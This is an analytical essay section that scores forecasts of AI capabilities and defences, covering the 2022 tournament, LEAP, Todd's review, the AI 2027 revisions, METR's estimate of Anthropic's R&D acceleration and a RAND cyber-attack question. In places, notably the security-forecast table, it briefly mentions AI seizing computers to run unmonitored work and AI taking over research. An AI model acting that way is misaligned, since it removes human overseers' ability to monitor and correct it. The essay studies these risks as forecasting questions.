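A judge resolving a question in 2050 may find that its author has died and that the test it relies on no longer runs. Tetlock and colleagues describe a good standard for the wording, which is that someone who could see the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Their own questions didn't always meet this standard, since people disagreed about when a country with an undeclared arsenal becomes a "declared" nuclear power.

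For the power-grid question, the archive would have to contain at least the following:

- the full wording, with definitions of "no human help", "takes control" and "by hand"
- a working copy of the simulated grid and its scoring rules, in the version that counts
- the start and end of the window, and the rule for voiding the forecast
- the records that settle whether the operators passed their drill, and a substitute in case those records stop or remain secret.

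If a question depends on official statistics, the archive also has to record which edition counts. Agencies revise their figures for years, so a forecast about cybercrime losses in 2031 might be right by the first published figure but wrong by the revised one. Lunsford and West could use only the latest versions of their data.

An archive should hold every person's probabilities, unrounded and dated, including each revision, because a group median isn't enough to calculate each person's score or to run the revision test on individuals. When niplav collected data from Metaculus, the site published only the community's combined forecast, so outsiders couldn't study individual forecasters. Storing a simple forecast made at the same time, such as an extension of the current trend, would also let researchers check later whether the experts did better.

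The archive has to include the questions that turned out to be void, embarrassing or dull, because a judge who sees only the surviving questions will have the same problem as Muehlhauser. Finally, the archive should name the institution that will resolve the questions, its successor and the resolution date, and the organisers should set aside money for the work. Open Philanthropy found that even the best-known long-range studies had often made no concrete plan to check their forecasts, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the researchers nor their funders ever checked them.

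## How forecasts of AI capabilities and defences have turned out

Enough forecasts of AI capabilities have now resolved to show a pattern, at least on benchmarks, but very few forecasts of defences have resolved yet.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

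Language models did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to these results.

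| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend on how fast language models improve. If the results were so closely linked that the least likely one never happened without the others, the chance of all four would be the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results were therefore 65 times as likely by the experts' figures as by the superforecasters' if the questions are independent, and less than 4 times as likely if they are effectively a single question about the pace of AI.

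Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they weren't generally biased towards pessimism. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

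Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

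The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose views on long-run risk to believe, which the organisers had hoped it would. A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions on mixed subjects measure skill rather imprecisely. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

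Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier contest, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

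### LEAP on coding and task length

The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, started in 2025, by which time forecasters could have learned from those misses. In its fourth wave, in November and December, panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was about five years ahead of the median expert's forecast.

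The result was surprising, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, but if GPT-5.2's five included the earlier three, the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five.

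In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours.

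| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is a minimum for the year's final figure, so the public's median forecast was already too low. The experts' median was only 18 minutes higher than METR's estimate, with more than seven months left in the year. By extrapolation, if horizons kept doubling every four months, which was roughly the recent trend, they would reach the experts' median in about two weeks and around 12 hours by the end of December.

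Superforecasters were less conservative here than experts, unlike in the 2022 tournament. They also seem to have changed their minds more. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and eighth waves, superforecasters' average rating on a ten-point scale rose by 0.39 and experts' by 0.20, which halved the gap between the groups. Routinely adjusting superforecasters' AI forecasts upward might therefore correct for a bias that they have already started to correct.

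### Todd's comparison

The broadest recent comparison is by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

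| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
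| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Todd's 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the 33% the institute reported, perhaps because the problem set changes, but both are far above the 2026 forecasts. The last row is provisional. OpenAI says it has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, but Todd notes that formal validation could take years. He had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

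Todd attributes some of his misses to hedging. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged benchmark gains in percentage points rather than ratios. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next step to add another two points will be far too low.

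Todd's ranking of the groups deserves less confidence. He picked the questions after learning the answers, and the finding fits his own argument from March 2025 that AI might reach human level by 2030. Company leaders mostly gave no probabilities in their interviews and essays, so nobody can score those statements for calibration. Todd's rule is that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18, which is up to three times as long. That is a large error for anyone preparing a defence, even if it is safer for capabilities to arrive later than forecast than earlier.

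### Wrong medians and poor calibration

Most of these results show that a median was too low, which happens half the time even to a calibrated forecaster. Judging calibration also requires the forecaster's probabilities or intervals. Todd reports that the results of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, while the other two came much sooner than the intervals allowed. If those were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of five about a quarter of the time.

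The 2022 tournament is better evidence of poor calibration than LEAP's published medians because its forecasters gave probabilities. They gave an average of 9.7% to four things that all happened, which is low by any measure. In LEAP, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, but that shows how much forecasters disagreed, not how likely any one of them thought a score of 33% in 2026 was.

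These outcomes are also correlated, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and AI revenue all depend on the same few models. A cautious reader might count only one outcome for each of three periods: Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, and LEAP in 2025 and 2026. Even if forecasters were well calibrated, their medians would be too low in all three periods one time in eight, so three low medians are weak evidence of poor calibration on their own. The size of the surprises makes the evidence considerably stronger. In Steinhardt's contest, the results lay in the far tail of people's forecasts. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts gave them about 25%.

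Forecasters between 2021 and 2025 therefore seem to have given too little probability to fast progress on benchmarks. It is much less certain whether experts forecast AI better than superforecasters, because the comparison depends on a few linked questions and the two groups' ranking has already reversed on METR's measure. The record is too short to show whether the same forecasters will underestimate progress again.

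### AI Futures and the 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project erred in both directions. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A year later, the group judged in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months. Todd reports that the figure has since risen to 70–90%, and he counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

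A single percentage hides large differences between the scenario's parts. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. The grade is a self-assessment, and the scenario describes its writers' single most likely story, not their median forecast. A forecaster whose most likely date is 2027 can have a median of 2028 or later without contradiction.

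The group's medians for particular milestones are easier to follow. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
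| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change was mainly due to coding. METR's new data showed horizons doubling faster than the group had thought, and one new model impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In November, the main reason was METR's report that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The November dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

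Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the fastest in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. A calibrated forecaster is surprised to that degree about one time in 25, so the group was unlucky, their model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high.

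They combined several methods to get their new dates. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and these gave a median of February 2027. This median is conditional on a speed-up that the model had given a very low probability. If the model was wrong about how fast AI would speed up research, the few matching runs may not be a good guide to what comes next. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

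### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Much of the November revision therefore depends on one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

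The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included several unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that Anthropic itself had calculated 1.7 when it excluded the newest of these models.

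Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for that gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

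METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The 80% is a judgement based partly on staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

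Uncertainty about the pace matters more for the AI Futures forecast than uncertainty about the cause. Applying the 80% to METR's figures gives these results.

| Total pace, compared with before | Part due to AI | Pace with only the AI part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.60 | 2.60 times |

The low-end figure of 1.24 is much less surprising. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, a range that includes this figure. Zvi revised his own views only slightly after reading METR's report. He pointed out that six weeks earlier an Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so anyone astonished in November had missed public evidence.

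Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. METR's team had some internal disagreements, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

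METR listed reasons why its figure could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so that a return to normal looks like acceleration. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

The writer Ramez Naam, the most detailed critic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not show how much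 of the gain came from AI, which is the quantity that AI Futures used.

It can even be hard to agree whether a capability threshold has been crossed. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecast of when that threshold would be crossed would now be hard to score, even though METR had access to far more data than any ordinary judge.

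### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Naam's larger objection is that benchmarks are a poor guide to how AI performs in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths for their own staff. Naam reads the data as showing that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Todd found accurate, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

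If horizons double every four months, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of just over two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But the staff choose which tasks to give the AI. If they hand over messier work as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat. Naam's data also comes from OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't directly test METR's estimate for Anthropic, and that estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

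Forecasts of wider effects have a mixed record too. Todd says most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Revenue grew faster than forecast. In biosecurity, forecasters expected AI to do well on a written virology test much later than it did, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Shifting every AI forecast towards faster change would therefore have improved the benchmark forecasts but made the laboratory one worse.

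A survey can guard against this by asking about both benchmarks and real-world impact. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, about half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the rest concerned real-world impact. Scoring the two halves separately would show whether a forecaster who is good at one is also good at the other.

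### The AI 2027 security forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, forecast how well companies would protect their models. It gave dated estimates for a fictional leading American company and a fictional Chinese one. Several estimates for the American company were for December 2026, but most of these cannot be scored from public information.

| Estimate for December 2026 | What a judge would need |
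|---|---|
| 95% chance of stopping a criminal gang from stealing the model within two months | Realistic attacks on the company, with published results |
| 100% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems | The best internal model's score, at no more than the cost of human experts |
| AI solves half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals 5 hours | Tasks timed with such a team |
| 20 of 2,000 employees with access to key secrets are leaking them | Counter-intelligence records |
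| Chinese sabotage slows the company's AI research by 1% | The same history without sabotage |
| 1% chance that AI could seize computers and run unmonitored work on them | Many comparable attempts |

The security level in the first row is the actual defence, and only its failures can be observed. A theft by a criminal gang would be evidence against the estimate, but a year without a known theft could mean good security, no serious attempt or a theft that nobody noticed. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. These incidents alone don't settle the last row, because Dean's definition requires that people can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely.

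One prediction can be roughly scored. Dean expected China to start unifying its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026. In August, Z.ai was still releasing its own open-weight model after its own safety tests. The public evidence therefore suggests he was wrong, though China could have started in secret.

Dean's scenario also presents an uncertain defence as certain. He polled about ten participants at a security workshop. On average, they gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover within a month that a state had stolen a leading American model in 2027. They gave a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently raise security to the highest level within six months if it learned that China had stolen a model with a perfect Cybench score. For such a model, the chance of both is about 15%. In the scenario, the government discovers the theft within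 a month, and the company reaches the highest level by the end of 2027, about a year after starting the effort. The participants had given a 41.5% chance that a leading data centre would reach that level before 2028, which Dean adjusted upwards because AI progresses quickly in his story. It would therefore be too harsh to score the story as though Dean had given each event a 100% chance. Using it to plan for when defences will be ready would also be too optimistic.

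### A resolved question about attacks

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed, left a public archive of its questions and their outcomes. Its question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be attributed to a state by a credible body, and disrupt services, for example for at least two hours. In total, 67 people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the question resolved "no".

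The Brier score of 0.0016 is excellent, but it measures little foresight because the archive's headline figure is the last forecast before the question closed, when almost all of the six months had passed. The crowd's probability in December, when the question opened, would be a fairer test. A single "no" is also too little evidence to tell whether 4% was a better forecast than 1% or 10%.

The question's wording may also have made "no" more likely. The judges resolved the question on the day it closed, so an attack in June that investigators linked to a state in August would not have counted. Attackers don't usually announce that they used AI, and investigators may be unable to tell whether they did.

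The outcome also doesn't show that any defence worked. The operators of power grids and hospitals may have stopped attacks, or no state may have tried one.

There appears to be no resolved public forecast of whether a defence would be ready within a stated time after a capability arrived. Nobody knows, then, whether forecasters are too optimistic about defences, too pessimistic or about right, so their long record of underestimating benchmark results can't be used to correct estimates of readiness. The question about the data centre is the first in Dean's polls to fall due, at the end of 2027, and it can be scored only if somebody tests the data centre's security and publishes the result.
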